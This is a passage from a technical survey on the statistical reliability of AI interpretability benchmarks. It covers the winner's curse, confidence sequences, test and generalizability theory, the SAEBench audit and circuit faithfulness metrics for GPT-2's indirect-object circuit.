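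Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that ignored one source of variation. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, or at least 50 percent instead of 5. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same mistake throughout brain imaging, where conclusions about faces or words strictly apply only to the particular ones in the study.

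Ball and colleagues showed how much the wording of a prompt can change a language model's score. They had GPT-4, now long outdated, count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 15 items. It was right on 61.2 percent of 500 lists when the question came before the list, and on 88.6 percent when the question came after it. The ordinary margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points, but it covers only the choice of lists. Moving the question, which most experimenters would have placed without thinking about it, changed the score by 27 points.

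Later critics argued that Clark's correction is often unnecessary. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters rarely pick words at random. They match the words in the two conditions for properties such as length, or rotate them between conditions, and either step greatly reduces the bias. This is a good defence of the matched prompts in circuit research, because if two methods run on the same templates, the difficulty of each template largely cancels out of the comparison. But template difficulty still affects a single faithfulness score, and matching doesn't make the comparison reliable if one method is better on some templates and worse on others.

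### Picking the best of several methods

Sampling error can push a method's score up or down, and these errors average out over many studies if the method was chosen in advance. But when researchers choose the method with the highest score, that score is too high on average. This bias is often called the winner's curse.

If ten methods are each truly 80 percent accurate and each is scored on its own set of 50 prompts, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50} = 0.057$, or 5.7 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will on average be about $1.54 \times 5.7 \approx 8.7$ points too high. (The exact binomial calculation gives 8.3.) A paper would report about 88 percent for a method no better than the other nine. With 500 prompts per method, the excess is about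 2.7 points. Using the same prompts for all ten methods reduces the excess, because an easy set of prompts raises all their scores, but some remains unless the methods make identical errors.

The ten "methods" could also be ten strengths of one steering vector, probes at ten different layers, or ten circuits found by the same algorithm with different settings. Readers often can't correct for this because papers don't report how many versions the researchers tried.

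Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 language-model leaderboards were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than this estimated bias. To check their correction for the bias, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it.

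Such a split is also the simplest remedy, but with 50 prompts in total, each half is too small to serve its purpose well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the data more efficiently in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They first fix a shortlist of candidates, then split a separate pool of questions many times and average the held-out results. In their experiments with prompt tuning, reporting the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

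### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies several of these ideas to tests that intervene on a model, such as ablation. The method starts by making the researcher declare three things: a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1 for each combination of the two. The quantity to estimate is the average

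$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

To score a circuit, the experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted version of it, copies the circuit's activations from the normal run into the corrupted one, and measures what share of the lost logit difference comes back. Shares below 0 count as 0 and shares above 1 count as 1, so overshooting on one prompt can't make up for falling short on another, as it can in the faithfulness formula. In the earlier example, that formula gave 0.80 to a circuit that overshot badly on one prompt and nearly lost the behaviour on the other. Scoring each prompt this way before averaging gives 0.51.

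Asiaee's main concern is that researchers look at results while an experiment is running. They check after 100 prompts, again after 200, and stop when the number looks good. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value when the sample size is fixed in advance, and each extra look adds another chance to miss. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19 percent.

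A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can then look as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants. The simplest construction divides the allowed error $\delta = 0.05$ among all possible sample sizes, giving $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ to the $n$-th. These shares add up to $\delta$. The interval after $n$ prompts, based on a general bound by Wassily Hoeffding, extends

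$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

to either side of the average. After 2,000 prompts this is 0.070, while the same bound for a sample size fixed in advance gives 0.030. The right to look early therefore more than doubles the width.

Asiaee recovers most of this loss with a construction based on betting. For every possible value of $\theta$, the procedure tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the interval excludes every value whose gambler reaches that multiple. When scores vary little from prompt to prompt, gamblers who bet against wrong values multiply their money quickly, and the interval shrinks much faster than Hoeffding's, which does not depend on how much the scores vary.

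The main test used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, with a limit of 2,000 prompts. A circuit is certified at a threshold once the whole interval lies above that threshold.

| Attention heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts to certify 0.90, betting | Prompts to certify 0.95, betting |
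|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Across these and other experiments with an image classifier, betting cut the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with Hoeffding's very cautious intervals. A lab that now uses ordinary fixed-size intervals shouldn't expect as large a reduction. Still, about a hundred prompts were enough to support a claim of at least 90 percent recovery, even with no limit on checking the results early. This is encouraging for small test sets, provided the scores are high and consistent and the prompts are drawn independently from the population in the claim.

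In the table, the circuit with 3 heads passes the 0.90 threshold almost as quickly as the one with 13, so passing it doesn't help to decide which heads belong in the circuit. To compare two candidates, Asiaee recommends running both on the same prompts and interventions. In one such comparison on the image classifier, two methods differed by 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 with Hoeffding's construction and 0.016 with betting, so only the betting result supports a real difference. A researcher who scans many candidates also has to divide the allowed error among them. With ten circuits, each would need a 99.5 percent interval to keep the overall confidence at 95 percent.

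### A sample from the wrong population

Asiaee states that the certificate applies only to the declared inputs, interventions and score. In the image experiments, each test replaced the values of some of a simplified network's internal units with their values from another image. One simplified network agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being replaced, but only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Both figures are precise, but a researcher who relied on the first while replacing units at the higher rate would be badly misled.

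A larger sample from the wrong population can be more misleading than a small one. Suppose the medical-advice detector is right on 95 percent of short, clean sentences but only 75 percent of the company's real messages. If it gets 19 of 20 clean sentences right, the Wilson interval is 76 to 99 percent, which barely excludes the true figure of 75 percent for real messages. If it gets 9,500 of 10,000 right, the interval narrows to 94.6 to 95.4 percent, and the company would be far more confident in an estimate that is 20 points too high.

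Reweighting can help if the test set contains every kind of input in the wrong proportions, but it can't make up for kinds that are missing. When Qiu drew all 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single project, only three of the 12 projects had enough tasks to be eligible, and no weighting of such a sample gives an unbiased estimate for the full benchmark. Likewise, if clean, short sentences make up 60 percent of the company's messages and the detector is right on 95 percent of those, its accuracy on all messages could be anywhere from 57 percent (if it gets all the others wrong) to 97 percent (if it gets them all right). To narrow that range, the company has to test some of the other messages.

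## Whether a benchmark can reliably rank methods

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to decide which of several methods is best. An error of two points can change the ranking if the methods differ by one point, but not if they differ by twenty. Psychologists have studied this problem in tests of people for over a century. Most of their theory applies to interpretability benchmarks if we treat the methods as test-takers and the prompts or datasets as questions.

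### Classical test theory

Classical test theory splits every observed score $X$ into two parts, $X = T + E$. The true score $T$ is the average a method would get over endless independent repetitions of the test, and $E$ is the error in one repetition. The theory takes errors to be unrelated to true scores, so the variances add up, and the reliability of the test is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

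This is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the methods. $T$ is "true" only in the sense that it stays the same across repetitions, so it includes any consistent bias in the test towards one method.

Rearranging the formula gives the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a method's observed score and its true score. De la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann (2026), in *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision*, write it as

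$$\mathrm{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Suppose a set of SAEs has scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the reliability is 0.75. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is then $2 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 1$ point. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, gives the smallest difference between two scores that is unlikely to be due to chance as $\sqrt{2} \times 1.96 \times \mathrm{SEM}$, which is 2.8 points here. If the scores follow a normal curve, about two thirds of all pairs of SAEs differ by less than that, so a reliability of 0.75 leaves most individual comparisons undecided.

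Matheson describes a convention that requires a reliability of at least 0.7 for basic research and at least 0.9 for important decisions about individuals. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the 0.7 threshold to language models that grade other models' output.

A test's reliability depends on what is being compared, because $\sigma_T^2$ does. Matheson's example is a bathroom scale, which always shows that a brick weighs more than a feather but is useless for finding small differences between bricks from one factory. If a benchmark's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, its reliability is $9/(9+1) = 0.90$ for very different methods, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. For variants of a single method, whose true scores have a standard deviation of half a point, it is $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.20$.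 Most papers that propose an improvement to an existing method compare variants of this kind.

### Estimating reliability

Nobody observes true scores, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated or divided tests. The three common ways to do this differ in what counts as error.

A test-retest estimate is made by scoring the same methods twice on the same test and correlating the results. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* points out that this assumes true scores stay constant between the two tests. That assumption is safer in interpretability than in psychology, because people learn and get tired but a finished SAE doesn't change. But if the prompts happen to suit one method, they will suit it both times, which makes the estimate too high for any claim about other prompts.

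A parallel-forms estimate compares results on two different sets of prompts built by the same recipe, so it counts variation due to the choice of prompts as error. This makes it more relevant to concerns about convenience sets, although it can't reveal a problem with the recipe itself.

Internal consistency needs only one round of testing. The usual statistic, coefficient alpha, compares the variance of the scores on each of $J$ datasets with the variance of their sum:

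$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

If the methods that do well on one dataset also do well on the others, the summed scores vary a lot and alpha is high. For example, if the scores on two datasets each have a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.5, the sum has a variance of 12, and $\alpha = 2 \times (1 - 8/12) \approx 0.67$. When errors are independent, alpha is a lower bound on reliability. *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education* notes that alpha can be well below the other estimates if the datasets measure several different things, so a low alpha doesn't always mean a noisy benchmark.

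### The Spearman–Brown formula

A longer test is usually more reliable, and a formula from 1910 predicts by how much. Put $k$ comparable tests together. The true scores add up in step, so their variance grows to $k^2\sigma_T^2$, while independent errors partly cancel and their variance grows only to $k\sigma_E^2$. Dividing true variance by total variance gives the new reliability:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

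As an invented example, suppose a benchmark averages over five datasets and has a reliability of 0.40. Extending it to 113 comparable datasets makes it 22.6 times as long, and

$$\rho_k = \frac{22.6 \times 0.40}{1 + 21.6 \times 0.40} = \frac{9.04}{9.64} \approx 0.94$$

Thirty datasets would already bring it to 0.80, and 68 would bring it to 0.90.

The formula assumes that the new datasets measure the same thing as the old ones, with similar spread and similar error. It also assumes that the errors on different datasets are independent, and in interpretability this is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose a researcher wants to compare two SAE designs and trains one SAE of each. If one of them benefits from a lucky random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), it may score higher on all 113 datasets. Say that true differences between designs make up 0.40 of the variance,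 training luck 0.30, and luck with the datasets 0.30. More datasets shrink only the last part, so the reliability rises to

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30/22.6} \approx 0.56$$

and not to 0.94. Prompts from a shared template cause the same trouble, which is why their effective sample size is so small.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and early 1970s to handle measurements with several sources of error. The theory gives each source, such as prompts, domains or training seeds, its own variance instead of using a single error term. These sources are called facets. The researcher estimates the variances from existing data (a "G study") and then uses them to predict the reliability of designs nobody has run yet (a "D study").

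The researcher also has to decide which facets to treat as samples. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a facet is random if the researcher wants to generalize beyond the levels tested, and fixed otherwise. The experimenters Clark criticised treated words as fixed when their conclusions required treating them as random.

For interpretability methods, let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance of the methods' true scores. The errors that can change a ranking come from methods being unusually good in particular domains ($\sigma_{MD}^2$), on particular prompts ($\sigma_{MI}^2$) and with particular training seeds ($\sigma_{MS}^2$). With $n_d$ domains, $n_i$ prompts in each and $n_s$ seeds, and assuming that retraining doesn't change which prompts suit a method, the reliability of the ranking is

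$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MD}^2}{n_d} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MI}^2}{n_d n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_s}}$$

Suppose a G study finds variances of 4 for methods, 6 for domains, 400 for prompts and 3 for seeds, in squared percentage points.

| Domains | Prompts per domain | Seeds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.34 |
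| 2 | 50 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.71 |

With two domains and one seed, adding prompts cannot raise the reliability above 0.40, even though prompts have by far the largest variance. Spreading the original hundred prompts over ten domains requires no extra runs and improves reliability about half as much as using ten times as many prompts.

The formula leaves out the overall difficulty of a prompt or domain because it cancels out when all methods are tested on the same ones. Absolute scores still depend on this difficulty, so they are less reliable than rankings. In a worked example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), teaching material from a US educational measurement society, the same variances give a reliability of 0.74 for a ranking and 0.68 for absolute scores.

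*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to benchmarks for AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. On nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. The model rankings were less reliable because some models do better with some scaffolds, and most benchmarks included only two. Adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.10, but spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. In interpretability, the language model that grades feature explanations may affect rankings as the scaffold does, since a different grader could favour a different method.

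A reliability estimate is uncertain, especially when few models or methods are tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five language models on four safety benchmarks and found that about 59 percent of the random variance came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. Its three alternative analyses gave reliabilities of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and all three intervals ran from zero to at least 0.75. Interpretability papers often compare about five methods, so they could rarely estimate reliability more precisely.

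### The SAEBench audit: noise in a single SAE

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, carried out the most thorough check of this kind in interpretability. It covers SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and examines six of its evaluations:

- Sparse probing picks the $k$ SAE features that best predict a label, such as the language of a text, and trains a probe on those alone. High accuracy with a small $k$ suggests that the SAE has captured the concept in a few features. It uses 5 datasets.
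- Sae-probes is a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for instance data in which all doctors are men. It then removes the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the $N$ features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this damages recognition of that class more than of others.
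- Automated interpretation scores verbal descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen features.
- RAVEL tries to use features to change one fact the model predicts about, say, a city, while leaving other facts alone.

Chanin first ran every evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed, so all of the spread in the scores is measurement error. The SAE had about 65,000 features and was trained on activations from Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from 2024.

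| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
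| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs that have each been scored once. It is about 3.9 standard deviations, rather than the 2.8 that Matheson's formula would give, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For TPP at $N=50$, this difference is nearly as large as the score itself. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold, though less than the paper states. The paper reports 1.6 standard deviations with three runs per SAE and 1.0 with five, but its own formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5.

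Most of these thresholds are small, but SAEBench's reliability also depends on how much SAEs differ from each other. Five runs on one SAE give only the standard error of measurement.

### Different designs and close variants

Chanin therefore trained two further groups of SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and scored them at many points during training. The first group contained four SAEs chosen to be dissimilar. Two used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features per token, one at 50 and the other at 100. The other two had the same settings but used a Matryoshka design, in which the first part of the dictionary must also work on its own.

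For this group, Chanin divided the standard deviation between SAEs by the standard deviation of the fluctuations within a training run. The ratio was about 14 for plain reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for sparse probing, 1.8 for automated interpretation and 1.0 for RAVEL's "cause" score. Putting the squared ratios into the reliability formula gives roughly 0.97 for sae-probes, 0.76 for automated interpretation and 0.50 for "cause". These figures overstate reliability because each design was trained only once, so differences due to training luck count as real differences between designs.

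The second group resembles what SAE researchers usually compare. It had four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, and Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds. This makes it possible to split a metric's variance into parts due to the variant, the training seed and fluctuation during training.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Fluctuation during training |
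|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Sae-probes, $k=1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 2% | 17% | 81% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20 percent less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics passed that mark. Four are basic measures that Chanin groups under reconstruction (one is the share of features that ever activate), and the others are sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and RAVEL's "disentangle" score. The shares are imprecise because there were only three seeds, and the test is a little harsh on metrics that improve steadily during training because it counts that improvement as fluctuation. Still, the contrast with the first group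 is large. Sae-probes is excellent for telling different designs apart but mediocre for telling close variants apart.

The split also shows where more data would help. For sparse probing at $k=1$, most of the variance comes from the training seed, so a researcher would have to train more SAEs per variant. Scoring one SAE at more points in training would help little. For sae-probes, averaging over several points in training should help more.

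Chanin also reports that for nine of 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Picking winners at random from the four variants would produce three different ones 38 percent of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 metrics, so the paper treats this result only as an illustration.

### Five datasets and 113 datasets

The two versions of sparse probing seem to offer a natural test of the Spearman–Brown formula. When the number of datasets rose from 5 to 113, the standard deviation at $k=1$ fell from 0.009 to 0.001. If the noise on each dataset were independent and equally large, 22.6 times as many datasets would divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{22.6} \approx 4.8$, giving about 0.002, so the actual drop was at least as large as expected.

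However, the versions differ in more than their number of datasets. Sae-probes also uses cross-validation to choose the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, by testing several strengths on held-out data. This makes the result less sensitive to how the probe is trained, so it could reduce the noise even without new datasets. The 113 datasets also cover kinds of task that the original five don't. To separate these effects, someone would have to run the old probes on the new datasets and the new probes on the old ones, and the audit includes neither experiment.

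Sae-probes' advantage in consistency between runs sometimes shrinks or disappears. Chanin repeated the five runs on three other SAEs. On one from Llama-3.1-8B, both versions had a standard deviation of 0.003 at $k=1$. On the original SAE at $k=5$, the standard deviations were 0.003 and 0.002. Sae-probes is probably the better choice overall, but we can't tell from these results how much reliability a benchmark gains per dataset.

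### Metrics that get worse as SAEs train

A metric of SAE quality should presumably improve as an SAE trains. In the first group, however, SCR and TPP both declined during training for all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more. At the usual setting of $N=10$, SCR declined for the two BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP improved for all four. Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training therefore holds only for the larger values of $N$.

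Chanin then used artificial data from SynthSAEBench, which generates activations by adding up features from a known list of 16,384, so an SAE's features can be compared with the true ones. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and measured how closely their directions matched the true directions. A good metric should rank the SAEs in about the same order as this measurement does.

Sparse probing mostly ranked SAEs reliably. For concepts that the SAEs had room to represent at least in part, its scores had a rank correlation with true quality of between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on $k$ and the type of concept. But at $k=16$, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their true quality varied widely. TPP's correlation with true quality was about zero at $N=10$. SCR's was 0.65 at $N=10$ but −0.64 at $N=500$, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at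 $N=10$, SCR scored a perfect dictionary, built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. The case against SCR is strong, but the evidence on TPP is more mixed than the recommendation suggests. At $N=500$, where TPP declines as real SAEs train, its correlation with true quality on the artificial data was 0.60 for features the SAEs had room for and 0.71 for features they had no room for. The higher correlation for the second group is hard to explain if TPP measures quality. The artificial data also come from one family of simple models, and they can't be used to test automated interpretation or RAVEL, which both need real language.

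### Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Reliability sets an upper limit on this. If two quantities have a true correlation of $r$ and we measure them with reliabilities $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$, the correlation we should expect to see is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

A metric with a reliability of 0.25 can have an expected correlation of at most 0.5 with true SAE quality, even if we know that quality exactly. In another of Chanin's results, different metrics ranked the dissimilar SAEs in fairly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for the close variants. The lower figure could mean that the metrics measure different things, but low reliability could also explain it. By the same formula, two metrics of the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.10, would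 have an expected correlation of 0.10.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, notes that a benchmark can be reliable, reproducing the same score, while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover. In one side experiment, for example, Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that every feature pointed in some other feature's direction. An SAE's encoder decides how active each feature is, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. The shuffled SAE is useless for reconstructing or editing activations.

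| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 |

The most repeatable metric in the audit, sae-probes, can't detect the damage to the decoder because it only uses the encoder. SCR, which Chanin advises against, detects it immediately. That doesn't make SCR a good way to rank working SAEs, but a researcher who reports only sae-probes because it is the most reliable metric has no evidence about the decoder.

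Psychologists use the term "construct underrepresentation" when a test misses part of the construct, the thing it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) discusses this problem for benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. On Denny Borsboom's account, the construct must really exist and cause the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores. Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other things, and people can trust a test when its scores show those relations. Researchers should therefore write down the network before they build the test.

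Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers. Of these, 53.4 percent offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 35.2 percent compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities.

Chanin's audit uses a small network of this kind, made up of two expectations: SAE quality should rise with training, and it should match the known features in artificial data. When a metric breaks one of these expectations, the expectation itself may be wrong. Training optimizes an SAE for sparse and accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that its features keep getting easier to interpret or edit. A falling TPP score could therefore reflect a real decline. Chanin treats it as a flaw in the metric, which seems more likely, but settling the question would require a separate measure of how useful the features are at each stage of training.

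## Circuits scored on template prompts

The most studied circuit in any language model is the one GPT-2 Small uses to predict the indirect object in sentences about Mary, John and the apple. Its published faithfulness is 87 percent. Several groups have since tested it in other ways, often on the same kind of sentence, and their results show how much that number depends on the details of the test.

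### The 26 heads and the 87 percent

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects to generate prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 prompts, the model's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

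In their explanation, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. They traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" has occurred before. "S-inhibition heads" pass this on to "name mover heads", which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads support this process or work against it, and some "backup" heads mostly take over the copying when the name movers are ablated.

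To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the grammar but carries no information about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it recovered

$$\frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} = 0.87$$

of the behaviour. (This formula leaves out the score of the fully ablated model, which Mueller and colleagues subtract.)

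Wang and colleagues did not treat this number as proof that they had found the right parts. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct answer, was more faithful than theirs, coming within about 0.1 of the full model. They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and checks whether both change in the same way. Removing random sets of heads produced only small differences. A deliberate search found a set that produced a difference of 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect, and the paper reports that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

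### What moved the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. (This is not the Miller who recommends error bars.) They compared seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two used the same procedure.

The choice of what to ablate had the largest effect. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they ablated whole heads. Two heads in the circuit could still exchange information over a connection that the circuit diagram leaves out. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the diagram, the median score rose well above 100 percent. The isolated circuit produced a stronger preference for the correct name than the full model did, which suggests that the omitted connections normally weaken this preference.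 Since the circuit is meant to reproduce the model's behavior, a score that high is evidence against the diagram.

The scores also depend on the replacement values. Resampling, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt, gave consistently lower scores than averaging when the test ablated whole heads, because it brings in the other prompt's content. The effect is clearer in another task that Miller and colleagues examined, where a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. If every component is replaced by its average, the model's accuracy is at chance, about a third. If the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it gets none right, because they push it towards a wrong answer.

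The score also depends on how many sentences go into the average, even though the circuit isn't scored on those sentences. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. The score rises with this number, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four to reproduce the 87 percent. They hypothesize that a small average still contains traces of particular names, which favour particular wrong answers, and that these traces cancel out in a larger average.

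A circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.4, 3.4 and 1. Dividing the averages gives $7.8/8.1 = 96$ percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 85, 85 and 1,000, which average 390. In the real data, too, averaging the percentages gave much higher scores, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Dividing the averages is more stable because a prompt on which the model has almost no preference can't dominate the result.

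The templates also come in two name orders, with either the receiver first ("Mary and John", then "John gave") or the giver first ("John and Mary", then "John gave"). When the two orders are scored separately, the giver-first prompts get consistently higher scores. Miller and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the S-inhibition heads may contribute to it, because they mainly pass on the position of the first "John", which differs between the two orders. The 87 percent figure combines both orders, so a different mix would have changed it.

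Within either order, scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, so a good average comes partly from prompts that overshoot offsetting prompts that fall short.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with zeros breaks the computation, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the connection can be left out. Both results are correct, and the choice of method depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. A researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include the decision to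 output a name at all should use zeros, while one who takes that decision for granted should use averages. For this reason, the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for several ablation methods side by side.

### Searching for the worst prompts

An average of 87 percent could mean that the circuit is slightly off everywhere or badly wrong on a few prompts. To find out, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuit and model differ most. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities,

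$$D = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

where $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. Identical predictions give 0. If the model were certain of a token, a divergence of $D$ would mean that the circuit gives that token a probability of $e^{-D}$, which is 55 percent for $D = 0.59$ but about 0.015 percent for $D = 8.83$.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits: the indirect-object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit for sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next parameter in a Python function's description. Each test pairs a prompt with a second one that supplies the replacement activations. In the original studies, the two prompts were closely matched. For instance, they had the same place and object, and only the names changed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso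 ran a million matched pairs for each task, and another million in which any prompt could be paired with any replacement prompt from the same task.

| Circuit | Average, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

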